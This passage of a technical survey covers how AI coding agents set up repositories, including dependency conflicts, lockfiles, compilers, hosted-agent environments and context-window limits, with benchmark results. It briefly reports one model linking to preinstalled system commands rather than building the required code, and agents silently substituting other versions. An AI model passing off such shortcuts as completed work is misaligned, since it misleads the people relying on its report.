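A template in the repository, such as `.env.example`, lists the names of the required settings, and safe defaults may let an agent run the tests without asking anyone for a password. The template also helps when the agent isn't allowed to open the real file. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can block access to `.env` with a rule that names that file, and the agent can still read `.env.example`.

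Defaults can be wrong for a particular machine, as with `127.0.0.1` in the example. They can also hide a missing setting. If a program silently uses a temporary database when no database address is set, its tests may pass without using the real one. No template can supply a key for a paid service, so an agent may invent one.

Programs can make missing settings much easier to diagnose by checking for them at start-up. In the orders example, `migrate.py` could begin with this:

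```
import os, sys
if not os.environ.get("DATABASE_URL"):
    sys.exit("DATABASE_URL is not set. Copy .env.example to .env and load it.")
```

The agent would then see the real cause instead of a message about a socket. This check wouldn't catch an address that is present but wrong. To catch that error, the program would also have to try connecting and report which address it used.

Cheng and colleagues include checks for essential files, folders and environment variables in their benchmark, and a harness could run similar checks before it accepts a setup.

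### Development containers and hosted agents

Developers define a development container in a file in the repository, usually `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json`. The file can specify an image, environment variables, commands to run after the container starts, and a second container for a database. These settings address most of the problems in the orders example. Developers still have to maintain the file, and an agent that can't run Docker can only read it as documentation.

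Hosted coding agents offer a setup script that runs before the agent starts. The script can install packages and prepare a database, but its settings may not reach the agent. *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026), a developer's guide, warns that Codex runs the script in a separate shell, so a `DATABASE_URL` exported there is not available to the agent. The guide recommends adding the `export` line to `~/.bashrc` or entering the variable in the environment's settings.

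OpenAI makes secrets available to Codex's setup script and removes them before the agent starts. This protects them from the agent, but also prevents it from running tests that need a real key. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes variables and setup scripts for Claude Code's hosted sessions, which can have the opposite problem. According to *Claude Code on the Web*, a developer's post, the variables reach the agent's session but not the setup script, so a script that needs an access token to download private code would fail.

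An agent may also fail to find packages that are already installed. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex*, a user describes installing a project's dependencies in the setup script and running the code successfully in the interactive shell. The agent then reported that one of those dependencies was missing. A difference in `PATH` between the interactive shell and the agent's environment could cause this, and running `which python` in both would show whether they use the same Python.

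Some research agents have a dedicated tool for saving settings. SetupX, for example, can set persistent environment variables, according to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026). A separate agent then checks the environment. It has no permission to change variables or install packages, so it can't accidentally repair a fault while looking for it.

### Do these remedies raise success rates?

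None of these studies compares the same repositories with and without a template, a start-up check or a development container. Pan and colleagues come closest to a direct test. For each repository, they gave SWE-agent, a general coding agent, a draft setup script and a list of required packages, services and settings. SWE-agent then built working environments for 62.0% of 200 Python repositories, up from 50.0% without this help, and the average share of tests that passed rose from 35.6% to 42.4%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the information about services and settings.

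Saving settings also doesn't help if the agent never discovers that it needs them. Graph2Env can record both services and settings, but missing ones still caused most of its remaining test failures. The agent had usually stopped at test collection, so it sometimes never started a service that the tests needed, such as a PostgreSQL server.

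## Version conflicts, compilers and system libraries

An agent can run the right instructions in the right folder and still end up with software that doesn't run, because the packages it installed don't work together. Package managers try to prevent this through dependency resolution, which means choosing one version of each package so that every declared constraint holds. But these constraints are often incomplete, and they rarely cover the compilers and system libraries that many packages need.

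### Choosing one version of each package

Suppose an invented project declares two dependencies, `charts` and `tables`, which both need a third package, `core`.

| Package | Available versions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `charts` | 2.0 | `core` 1.2 or later |
| `tables` | 1.0 | `core` 1.4 or later, but below 2.0 |
| `core` | 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 | None |

`charts` accepts all three versions of `core`, but `tables` rules out 1.3 and 2.0. The only solution is therefore `charts` 2.0, `tables` 1.0 and `core` 1.5.

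Then the developers of `core` release version 1.6, which lacks a function that `tables` 1.0 uses. The new version meets both constraints, and package managers such as pip normally install the newest version that does, so the next person to install the project gets `core` 1.6. The installation finishes without an error, but the program crashes when it first creates a table. The old combination would still work, but the packages' metadata doesn't record this, so an agent has to work out from the crash that it needs `core` 1.5.

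Some sets of constraints have no solution. If the project later requires `charts` 3.0, which needs `core` 2.0 or later, no version of `core` satisfies both `charts` and `tables`. Repeating the installation can't help, so somebody has to relax a requirement or find a newer release of `tables`.

Real projects are much larger, and a resolver can't try every combination of versions, because thirty packages with ten versions each have 10^30 combinations. Machine-learning projects are particularly difficult because their packages often accept only a narrow range of each other's versions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of acme, whose optional parts use the frameworks TensorFlow and JAX. In their trial runs, an agent failed to set it up even after several attempts.

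### Why old installations stop working

If a project doesn't pin its dependency versions, the result of installing it can depend on the date. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 30 dependencies, including indirect ones, and each has a 3% chance per year of a release that breaks the project. If these risks are independent, the chance that none of them breaks it within a year is 0.97^30, or about 40%. Over three years, the chance falls to 0.97^90, or about 6%. Because indirect dependencies count, a project with a short manifest can still be fragile.

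Wang and colleagues found that 5 of the 10 DeployBench tasks with older code needed changes to work with current compilers and libraries, compared with 3 of the 41 recent ones. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 40.0% of the older tasks and 53.7% of the recent ones, but with only ten older tasks, this gap could easily be due to chance.

Developers can pin a dependency, or fix it to one exact version, as in `core==1.5`, so that new releases don't unexpectedly change what gets installed. Pins in a manifest often cover only direct dependencies, so indirect ones can still change unless a lockfile pins them too.

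Exact pins can fail too. A package's owner may delete the pinned release from the registry, the public server that hosts packages. The release may also be too old for the installed runtime. NumPy 1.19.5, for instance, has prebuilt files for Python 3.6 to 3.9. On Python 3.12, pip has to compile it from source, which usually fails because the old build scripts rely on parts of Python that have since been removed. An old release may also have prebuilt files for Intel and AMD processors but none for the ARM processors in newer Macs and some servers.

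The runtime can also be too old for the code. The business software ERPNext runs on a framework called Frappe, whose latest source code required Python 3.14 when Zhou and colleagues tested it. Their container had Python 3.11. One agent, Qwen Code, used that version and stopped at a syntax error. SetupX detected the requirement but installed Python 3.13 and an older release of Frappe. ERPNext and Frappe then loaded, but the full service never ran because SetupX failed to start the database. Choosing an older release can be a sensible compromise, but the user may not want one, so the agent should at least report the change.

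### The FHEMPY lockfile

FHEMPY is a Python extension for smart-home automation. It uses the package manager Poetry, whose lockfile is called `poetry.lock`. Zhou and colleagues describe how Repo2Run failed to set it up:

1. The agent ran `poetry install`, which failed because of a conflict among the locked dependencies.
2. It repeated similar commands, which did not resolve the conflict.
3. It gave up on Poetry and used `pip install`. pip doesn't read `poetry.lock`, so it chose versions itself.
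4. The installed versions drifted away from the ones in the lockfile, and this caused a series of further dependency errors.

The lockfile was the best record of which versions the developers had used together. When the agent switched from Poetry to pip, it stopped using the lockfile and began debugging a combination of versions that perhaps nobody had tested. The switch probably looked like progress because the original error message went away. By then, returning to Poetry might not have been enough, since the packages pip installed stay in place unless the agent restores an earlier state.

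One entry in SetupX's collection of advice from earlier setups covers this situation. Its advice is to inspect `pyproject.toml` and `poetry.lock`, then run the whole installation through Poetry. SetupX had recommended this entry 63 times. A language model judged that it helped in 37 cases and failed in 15, with the rest unclear.

The advice doesn't explain how to find the cause of the conflict, which is the hardest part. An agent should look for the packages named in the error message and check whether the lockfile is compatible with the installed version of Python. If developers changed the manifest without updating the lockfile, `poetry lock` updates it to match, and recent versions of Poetry keep the already locked versions where possible. This changes far fewer package versions than letting pip choose them all again.

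### Mistakes that come from the model

A model's knowledge of package versions ends with its training data. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often agents rely on that old knowledge. Their 60 small programming tasks, such as starting a Python project for matrix calculations, named no package or version. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs (29%) in which it used the expected package. OpenCode, another coding agent, did so in 54 of 139 such runs (39%) with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

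The mistake was most common where agents had to type a version themselves. GitHub Actions has no installation command, and both agents wrote an outdated version in all 30 of their runs. They typically chose `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. Neither agent made the mistake in Python or JavaScript projects, mainly because they used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which look up the latest release. The agents differed most on Maven, a build tool for Java. Opus checked the online registry in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated version in 6, while DeepSeek checked in 14 and declared an outdated version in 19.

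An outdated version can be the right choice. One task called for a Kotlin project that runs on Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old version of Kotlin on purpose. Choosing a compatible version matters even more in repository setup, because the developers wrote the existing code for particular versions and the newest release may break it. An agent setting up an old project should therefore look up which versions exist and choose one that suits the code.

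Sharma and colleagues built a tool, also called YUL, that checks each dependency against the registry before the agent can add it. If the version is outdated or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and reports the problem. The agents ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 Opus runs and 52 of 54 DeepSeek runs that involved outdated versions. The same rule could do harm in repository setup. YUL rejects `pandas<3` because it excludes the latest release, but a project may have that limit because its code doesn't work with pandas 3. A check for setup could instead confirm that the version exists and supports the installed runtime.

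Agents sometimes treat a correct answer from the registry as suspect. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek flagged YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, a hidden instruction from an attacker. In one run it wrote that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus never flagged the message this way. Sharma and colleagues note that Claude Code instructs its model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode presents them as tool errors. The models also differ, so the presentation may not fully explain the results.

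A model may also confuse import names with package names. To prevent this, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella gave their tool a prepared list of matching pairs, such as `sklearn` and `scikit-learn` (*The Last Dependency Crusade*, 2025).

Models also invent packages. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues of 576,000 code samples from 16 models, in which at least 5.2% of the recommended packages did not exist. An invented name normally causes an error, which an agent can correct. But an attacker may register the name and publish malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds, and checking that the package exists no longer reveals the mistake.

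### Compilers, headers and binary compatibility

Many packages contain native code, which a compiler has translated into instructions for one type of processor. To build such a package from source, an agent needs the right compiler and build tools, the libraries that the code uses, and their headers, which are files that list the libraries' functions for the compiler. On Linux, the headers often come in a separate package, such as `libpcap-dev`.

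A prebuilt package avoids compilation, but it must be binary compatible with the software around it. Compiled code relies on details such as how another library arranges its data in memory, and these can change between versions. Packages compiled for NumPy 1, for instance, may crash with NumPy 2 even if their source code needs no changes. Installing a newer build of the package or an older NumPy solves the problem.

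GPU software adds more versions that have to match. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, depends on the driver that controls the hardware. A machine-learning framework such as PyTorch needs a build that works with both, and any package with its own GPU code must match the framework. Mistakes are easy to miss because a version of PyTorch without GPU support imports normally and runs on the CPU. The driver is installed on the host computer, so an agent inside a container can't replace it.

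In DeployBench, 50 of the 51 tasks had at least one failed run. Wang and colleagues had another agent diagnose those runs, and it attributed failures to package or version problems in 41 of the 50 tasks, to compiling native code in 41, and to GPU setup in 23. Most tasks had more than one kind of problem. One task used code from a 2014 paper on image generation, and its failures involved the wrong version of the framework Theano, a missing CUDA toolkit and an outdated copy of another library.

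### Building popular C and C++ projects

*CXXCrafter* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to build 100 popular C and C++ projects with the standard commands of each project's build system. Each build started in a new container, usually with Ubuntu 22.04 and no dependencies. Only 21 projects built. Of the other 79, 51 lacked a dependency, 17 had a missing or unsuitable build tool, and 11 needed a different command. In 28 of the 51 projects that lacked a dependency, the documentation did not mention it.

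Four programmers then spent about 153 hours repairing the errors one by one, which got another 65 projects to build, for a total of 86. They recorded the cause of each error.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Library not installed | 263 |
| Library installed where the build did not look for it | 10 |
| Wrong version of a library | 11 |
| Compiler or other tool missing or in conflict | 58 |
| Wrong version of the build system | 6 |
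| Wrong command, configuration or platform | 30 |
| Other, such as mistakes in the source code | 6 |

More than two thirds of the errors were caused by missing libraries. Version conflicts were much rarer, although some of the 58 tool errors were also conflicts. An agent that can identify the right system package from an error message can therefore fix most of the errors.

Yu and colleagues' agent, CXXCrafter, first collects the project's dependencies, build files and relevant documentation. A model then writes a Dockerfile, and a program runs it and returns any errors for the model to correct, up to ten times. With GPT-4o, the agent built 587 of 752 projects (78%), including 75 of the original 100. The researchers judged success by inspecting the build commands and logs. Successful builds among the 100 projects took about 15 minutes and cost $0.41 on average.

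Most of the benefit came from correcting errors. Without that step, the agent built 22 of the 100 projects, about as many as the standard commands. Without the initial search for dependencies and documentation, it built 48. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 10 made no real difference (74 projects instead of 75), so the remaining failures probably needed a different approach. The agent had particular trouble with complicated installations such as CUDA. Its scores may also overstate how well it would do on ordinary software, since CompileAgent did much worse on the lesser-known projects in Build-Bench.

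The agent also built three projects that the programmers couldn't. One was cquery, a code-navigation tool. The programmers had tried several versions of the compiler Clang on Ubuntu 22.04, but the project's build script used Clang 7, which did not work properly on that system. CXXCrafter suggested Ubuntu 20.04, which solved the problem. When an old component is incompatible with the operating system, switching to another version of the system can be easier than continuing to adjust the component.

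### Code from 2003 and a different processor

*CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) tested 19 models on 15 build tasks in September 2025. For each task, the model received the unmodified source code of an open-source program and had to build a working copy. Checks then ran the built program. For curl, which transfers data over the internet, they tested whether it reported the right version and could make web requests.

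A small change in the task could make it much harder. Models built curl with its standard settings in 96% of single attempts, but in 2% when the task asked for a version that contained all its own libraries and ran on an ARM64 processor. Only Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded, using 36 commands to download the source code of four libraries, compile each for ARM64 and build curl with them.

The hardest tasks also included source code from 2003, which current compilers often reject. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini couldn't compile the 2003 version of GNU Coreutils, a set of basic commands such as `ls` and `cp`. It created links to the copies already on the system instead, and these failed the checks. Some runs on the benchmark needed 135 commands and about 15 minutes to produce one working program. The models tested are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do much better.

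### Adapting old code to new libraries

Sometimes an agent can't easily install the old library that a program needs, so it has to change the program. DeployBench includes SILT, a data storage system from 2011 that no longer compiles on modern systems. SILT uses a private header of the C library and outdated calls to the encryption library OpenSSL. It also relies on "atomic" types that TBB, a library for running work in parallel, no longer includes. These types are variables that several parts of a program can safely change at the same time.

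GPT-5.4-Mini corrected some file paths and replaced some simple types but couldn't replace the missing TBB feature. It stopped and reported that the setup was only partly complete. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility header that provides the old TBB types using `std::atomic` from modern C++. It also changed eight other source files, and the program passed DeployBench's hidden test.

A compatibility header lets most of the program keep using the old names. But it is risky in parallel code, where a small difference between the old and new types may cause an error only occasionally. A short experiment could miss such an error, so the project's own tests would be a valuable extra check.

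SILT is a single case, but agents generally have similar difficulty. *Update from Hell* (2026) tests whether they can repair projects after a dependency upgrade breaks them. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each in several harnesses. The best combination of model and harness repaired 49.3% of the projects, and 65 tasks were not solved by any combination. The agents mostly read the installed package's source code and ran the tests, and they looked up documentation less often. This is reasonable because the installed code shows exactly which functions exist, but release notes might have explained what replaced the missing ones.

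When setting up a repository, finding the old version is usually better than adapting the code. If the old version has disappeared or no longer runs, an agent may have to adapt the code.

### Dependency lists written by agents

Agents now write whole projects that other people and agents then have to set up. In October 2026, Vangala and Malik examined the dependency lists of such projects for *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026). They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist the same 50 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. The tasks included analysing a spreadsheet file and reading QR codes. Each prompt asked for a complete project that would run on a clean Ubuntu system, with an exact version for every direct and indirect dependency. The paper does not give the exact versions of the models.

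The lists differed greatly. Vangala and Malik measured agreement by dividing the number of packages in both lists by the number in either, ignoring versions. The lowest average agreement was 7%, between Codex and Gemini on the JavaScript tasks. Agreement was highest in Python, but still below 50% for every pair of agents. The two lists had no package in common in 63.3% of the JavaScript comparisons and 36.0% of the Python ones.

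Claude Code's lists also varied between runs. It did each task three times, and the three lists were not identical in any of the 183 cases the researchers could compare.

Low agreement doesn't mean the lists were wrong, because two good programs can use different libraries for the same job. The agents may also have differed in how many indirect dependencies they listed, which would lower agreement even if their programs were similar.

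More seriously, the lists often didn't match the agent's own program. In JavaScript, the program never loaded about 49% of the listed packages when it ran, and about 62% of the packages it did load were missing from the list. Many of the missing packages were probably indirect dependencies, which npm, JavaScript's package manager, installs automatically, so leaving them off the list wouldn't necessarily stop the program from working. The measurement also covers only one run of each program and misses C++ libraries compiled into the program.

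The projects often failed at first but were easy to repair. Claude Code's projects ran at the first attempt in 96% of JavaScript tasks and 86% of Python tasks, but only 36% of C++ tasks and 18% of Java tasks. After up to ten rounds of repair, all of them ran, and the other two agents reached at least 94% in every language. In 28 of its 32 initial C++ failures, Claude Code had assumed that a system library was already installed. It repaired all 28 after seeing the error.

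This suggests two problems for future repositories. A repository's original setup may depend on system libraries that the author's computer happened to have, and nobody will notice until someone tries to build it on a clean machine. The project may also have more dependencies than it needs. Claude Code added an outside package in about 92% of the tasks that Vangala and Malik identified as ones a language's standard library could handle alone. If each dependency carries the illustrative 3% yearly risk used earlier, a project with 10 dependencies has a 74% chance of going a year without a breaking release, compared with 40% for a project with 30.

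Agents could avoid much of this by removing unused packages and testing the project in an empty container before they finish. They should also let the package manager create the lockfile, because a model that writes indirect dependencies from memory is likely to get some wrong.

### Lockfiles and date limits

A lockfile is the best starting point when a repository has one, provided the agent also uses a suitable runtime version. It saves the agent from choosing package versions. But a lockfile doesn't normally include compilers, system libraries or GPU drivers, and it can't restore a deleted release.

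If a project has no lockfile, an agent can limit the package index to releases from before a certain date. The package manager uv does this with its `--exclude-newer` option. The date of the last commit is a good one to try, since the project probably worked with the packages available then. In the invented example, a date just before the release of `core` 1.6 would make the installer choose `core` 1.5, and the agent wouldn't need to understand the crash. The method is less reliable if the developers were already using old packages at the time, and it doesn't apply to system libraries unless the agent also uses an old system image or a dated archive of system packages.

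The closest published test of this idea is part of PLLM, a tool that Bartlett and colleagues built for short Python scripts. For each package, PLLM retrieves a list of releases from PyPI and keeps those from the period of the chosen Python version. A model picks a release from this list. PLLM then builds a container, runs the script and gives the model any error so it can try again. It can also test neighbouring Python versions at the same time.

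The model Gemma-2 9B repaired an average of 203 of 422 sampled scripts with the release lists and 171 without them. The lists helped Llama 3.1 and Mistral even more. But the larger Gemma-2 27B repaired 187 with the lists and 207 without them, so the benefit may depend on the model. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the dates from the effect of knowing which versions exist.

On the full set of 2,891 scripts, which Horton and Parnin also used for DockerizeMe, PLLM made about 22% more repairs than PyEGo and 16% more than ReadPyE, two older tools that look up packages in a prepared database. The comparison may favour PLLM because Bartlett and colleagues combined the results of ten PLLM runs, while the other tools ran once.

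### Combining models with solvers

A constraint solver is better suited than a language model to checking hundreds of constraints. It takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. *SMTpip* (2026) applies one to Python packages. On 159 projects with dependency conflicts, it resolved 114 and took 227 seconds in total, while pip resolved 112 and took 946 seconds.

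The solver therefore found few solutions that pip had missed. Its main advantages are speed and a clear answer when the constraints contradict each other. That answer could save an agent from useless retries. In the invented example, a solver would immediately report that `charts` 3.0 and `tables` 1.0 can't be installed together. It would not detect the problem with `core` 1.6, because the declared constraints allow that version.

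A model can help fill such gaps. *Breaking the Dependency Chaos* (2026) describes SMT-LLM, which uses a model to supply missing package information and classify errors, and the Z3 solver to choose versions. In the example, the model could infer from the crash that `tables` 1.0 needs `core` below 1.6 and add that constraint. The solver would then choose `core` 1.5. This seems better than having the model guess versions, as in PLLM, but it still depends on the model interpreting the error correctly.

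All of these tools focus on Python packages, so they would be little help with most of the errors that Yu and colleagues recorded, which occurred because a system library was missing.

### Prebuilt images

A prebuilt container image avoids the problem of choosing versions because the software in it is already installed. If the developers keep a working image, an agent can start from it and skip most of the setup. The image still works if a registry later deletes one of the packages.

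Images still depend on the computer that runs them. An image for Intel processors may run slowly or not at all on ARM, and GPU software inside it still needs a suitable driver on the host. An old image also contains old security flaws. Storage can become a problem with many projects. Yu and colleagues' experiments produced more than 50 terabytes of data, including images and cached files.

An image and its Dockerfile can also give different results, because an unpinned `apt install` or `pip install` line may install different package versions each time someone rebuilds the image. Developers who want a setup to last should therefore save the finished image as well as the Dockerfile, and rebuild from the Dockerfile regularly to find out when it breaks.

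## Long logs, large codebases and the limits of the context window

An agent that fixes version conflicts and compiler errors one at a time may run the same installation many times. The harness adds the output of each attempt to the prompt, along with directory listings, documentation and source files. Bin and colleagues describe a failed attempt to set up Prometheus, a monitoring system, in which the agent kept switching between Go installations, builds, downloads and changes to proxy settings. Many of these commands timed out, and each made the prompt longer.

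### How the prompt grows

Because the harness resends the whole prompt at every step, text from an early step counts many times. Suppose the starting prompt has *b* tokens and each step adds *k* tokens, which include the model's command and its output. The first request then has *b* tokens, the second has *b* + *k*, and the last of *n* requests has *b* + (*n* − 1)*k*. The added parts come to *k* times the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1), which equals *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The total input is therefore:

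*nb* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt, adds 1,000 tokens per step and resends the full history with each request, it sends about 1.2 million tokens over 45 steps (225,000 for the repeated prompt and 990,000 for the accumulated history), even though the last request has only 49,000. Over 90 steps, it would send about 4.5 million.

Suppose the agent tries to build a C++ library at step 10, the build fails, and the harness keeps the whole 10,000-line log. At 12 tokens per line, the log has 120,000 tokens, and the harness sends it with each of the remaining 35 requests. That adds 4.2 million tokens, more than three times as many as the rest of the run uses. If the agent repeats the failed build at step 20 and gets the same log, the next request has 265,000 tokens.

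The bill grows more slowly than these totals because providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt if they have already processed it. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by coding agents. With ideal reuse, 98.6% of the input tokens would qualify for the lower price. Ignoring this discount would make the runs look about seven times as expensive as they were.

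Kumar and Pandey also found that very long outputs are rare. The median output had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness, and the longest had 33,494. However, these runs were on general coding tasks, and the collection left out runs that reached the step limit. Long logs are probably more common in repository setup, which consists mostly of installing and compiling.

### When the prompt no longer fits

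A request of 265,000 tokens fits in the context windows of some models but not others. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and about a million for GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT 5.6 Sol. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists a window of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex.

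A request that exceeds the context window may fail. Some harnesses drop the oldest text instead. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, agents had to repeat tool calls to recover the text that had been dropped. In repository setup, the oldest text usually includes the README and the manifest, because agents tend to read those first.

Agents seem to rarely overflow the context window in ordinary command-line work. Belcak and colleagues let the history grow freely on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The median run's longest request had between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. However, at least one run with Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 200,000 tokens, the model's limit.

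### When the harness cuts the decisive line

Many harnesses shorten long outputs before the model sees them. Eliseeva and colleagues used a 5,000-character limit, which would leave about 100 of the example log's 10,000 lines.

The lines an agent doesn't see can easily include the one that explains a failure. When pip can't compile a package, the last lines of its output often show only that the build failed, while the compiler's error about a missing header is further up. In a parallel build, other jobs may print hundreds of lines after the first error.

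*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines how seven agent frameworks shorten tool output. Two have a general method, and both cut by position regardless of content. One keeps only the first 500 characters, which works poorly for build logs because they usually begin with routine messages. The other removes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. The researchers also tested an agent that analysed recorded system activity. It made 68 tool calls when the harness damaged 40% of its tool results, and 53 after they repaired the harness.

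A notice that text is missing can help the agent recover it. In the runs that Kumar and Pandey examined, harnesses shortened fewer than 1% of outputs, but 367 of the 600 runs had at least one shortened output. The agent's next command was a narrower request in 76.9% of cases when the notice suggested a way to find the missing part, such as searching with `grep`, and in 44.0% when it made no suggestion, though the second figure is based on only 50 cases.

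None of these studies shows how often a shortened log causes a setup to fail. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes per output on 12 repository tasks. The researchers called the test inconclusive because they had saved only the first 2,000 characters of each result and could not tell whether any output had reached either limit.

### When a summary drops a fact

Many harnesses have a model summarise a long history and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. An agent setting up a repository can recover much of what a summary leaves out, because installed packages and edited files stay on disk. But the disk rarely records the reasons for a choice. An agent may have installed `core` 1.5, from the earlier example, because version 1.6 crashes. If the summary omits that reason, the agent might later upgrade `core` and bring the crash back. The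 summary might also omit which of two virtual environments works, and the agent could then install the remaining packages in the wrong one.

Salle and colleagues measured such losses on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, despite explicit instructions from the harness to keep important constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

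The same researchers studied 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent. Summaries lost 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Setup tasks often include such instructions, like the one in DeployBench not to use Docker.

Compacting an agent's context into a summary can lose information, even early in a task. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent's first compaction came before it had built anything. The summary left out an earlier decision, and the agent's behaviour changed. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web search in which a scheduled summary left out four facts that the agent had already verified.

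A summary can also preserve something that is no longer true. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), the available tools changed between tasks, and agents that had a summary of earlier work were more likely to miss the new ones. Similarly, a note such as "no compiler available" could mislead a setup agent that has since installed one.

### When the model uses a long prompt badly

Even when everything fits in the context window, models tend to become less accurate as prompts get longer. *Slipstream* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% even though all the relevant information was still in the prompt. On LOCA-bench, most models completed more than 70% of tasks when the description of the environment was 8,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Scores fell quickly with longer descriptions, and the gap between stronger and weaker models began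 to widen at around 32,000 tokens.

Newer models have the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as the prompt grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They made the least use of evidence in the middle of the prompt.

*LEAPS* (2026) found that as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models stayed fairly good at recalling a stated fact but became steadily worse at tracking a state through a series of changes. Repository setup requires both skills. For example, an agent may have to recall the test command from a README and work out which version of NumPy is present after two upgrades and a removal. Running `pip list` means the agent only has to recall the version, and it puts the answer at the end of the prompt.

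### Token use and failure on DeployBench

GPT-5.3-Codex, the most successful model on DeployBench, used an average of 2.12 million input tokens over 44.5 steps, or about 48,000 per step. If its prompts started at 5,000 tokens and grew evenly, each step added about 2,000 tokens and the last request had about 90,000, less than a quarter of the model's window. Some runs must have been longer, but Wang and colleagues do not attribute the end of any run to a full context window. All 255 runs across the five models ended because the agent stopped by itself, ran out of time or reached the step limit.

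Every model used more tokens in failed runs than in solved ones. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 2.69 million tokens in failed runs and 1.63 million in solved ones, and Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 2.94 million and 1.49 million. It is at least as plausible that failing led to the long prompts as that long prompts caused the failures. An agent that gets the software working can stop, while one that doesn't often keeps trying, and each attempt resends the whole history. With the estimated 2,000 tokens per step, a run of 38 steps uses 1.60 million tokens and a run of 50 steps uses 2.70 million, so twelve extra steps would explain the whole gap for GPT-5.3-Codex. Difficult tasks also need more steps and are more likely to fail, whatever the length of the prompt.

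Waiting can also increase token use. In 1,299 of 2,820 shell commands run by Gemini-3.1-Pro, the tool stopped waiting before the command had finished. The agent then often had to check again, resending the full history each time. *SW-A²-Bench* (2026) reports a similar case from a different task, where an agent without a working environment spent 6.5 minutes on 22 package operations. Models that used more tokens did not consistently fail more often. Gemini-3.1-Pro used the most tokens on DeployBench and had the third-best success rate, while GPT-5.4-Mini used the fewest and had the worst.

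The five root causes that Wang and colleagues identified were problems with packages, GPU setup, compilation, expected output files and system-level execution. Context loss is not on the list, but that is weak evidence that it played no part, because the agent that diagnosed the failures inspected the final machine and the verifier's output, not the history of the run. If an agent had read about a package and later forgotten it, the diagnosis would only have been that the package was missing.

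It is also unclear whether the harness summarised the history, because the paper does not give the setting. By default, the summariser described in OpenHands' documentation starts once the history exceeds 120 events and keeps the first four events unchanged. A step usually produces two events, an action and a result, so an average GPT-5.3-Codex run would have stayed below that limit. Runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged about 58 steps, so many would have crossed it. However, according to OpenHands' evaluation guide, the harness keeps the full history unless someone configures a summariser.

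Context-window overflow therefore explains few of these failures, if any. Poor use of long prompts may explain more, since 48,000 tokens is well within the range where accuracy declined in other tests. Researchers would need to repeat the same setup tasks with shorter prompts to find out.

### Summarising the history

Belcak and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on other long tasks. They compared keeping the full history with limiting the prompt to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six benchmarks. When the prompt neared the limit, the model wrote a summary and continued with only the summary and the original task. Success rates changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points.

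In the most extreme version, the agent started again from a summary after every action. GPT 5.6 Sol passed 84.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks this way, compared with 87.6% with its full history. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 51.8% with summaries and 47.2% with its full history. The length of the history doesn't seem to have been a major obstacle on these tasks, although shorter prompts could have helped the agents and offset some harm from lost details. Most of the full histories were also shorter than those on DeployBench.

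Belcak and colleagues estimate that their limits made the long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper. The estimate assumes that providers pass on the lower cost of processing short prompts, but advertised per-token prices are usually the same at any prompt length.

Repeatedly summarizing the context can lower some models' scores. Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce machine-learning papers, with a model summarizing the context whenever the prompt reached a token threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 out of 1 with a threshold of 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 with 160,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at every threshold. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries made no clear difference to Opus's score but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. These results are imprecise because they come from three papers with two runs each.

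The timing of summaries could matter too. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to choose when to summarise, ideally after it has finished one stage of the work. In repository setup, it would make sense to summarise after a successful build rather than midway through a search for a missing library.

### Hiding old outputs

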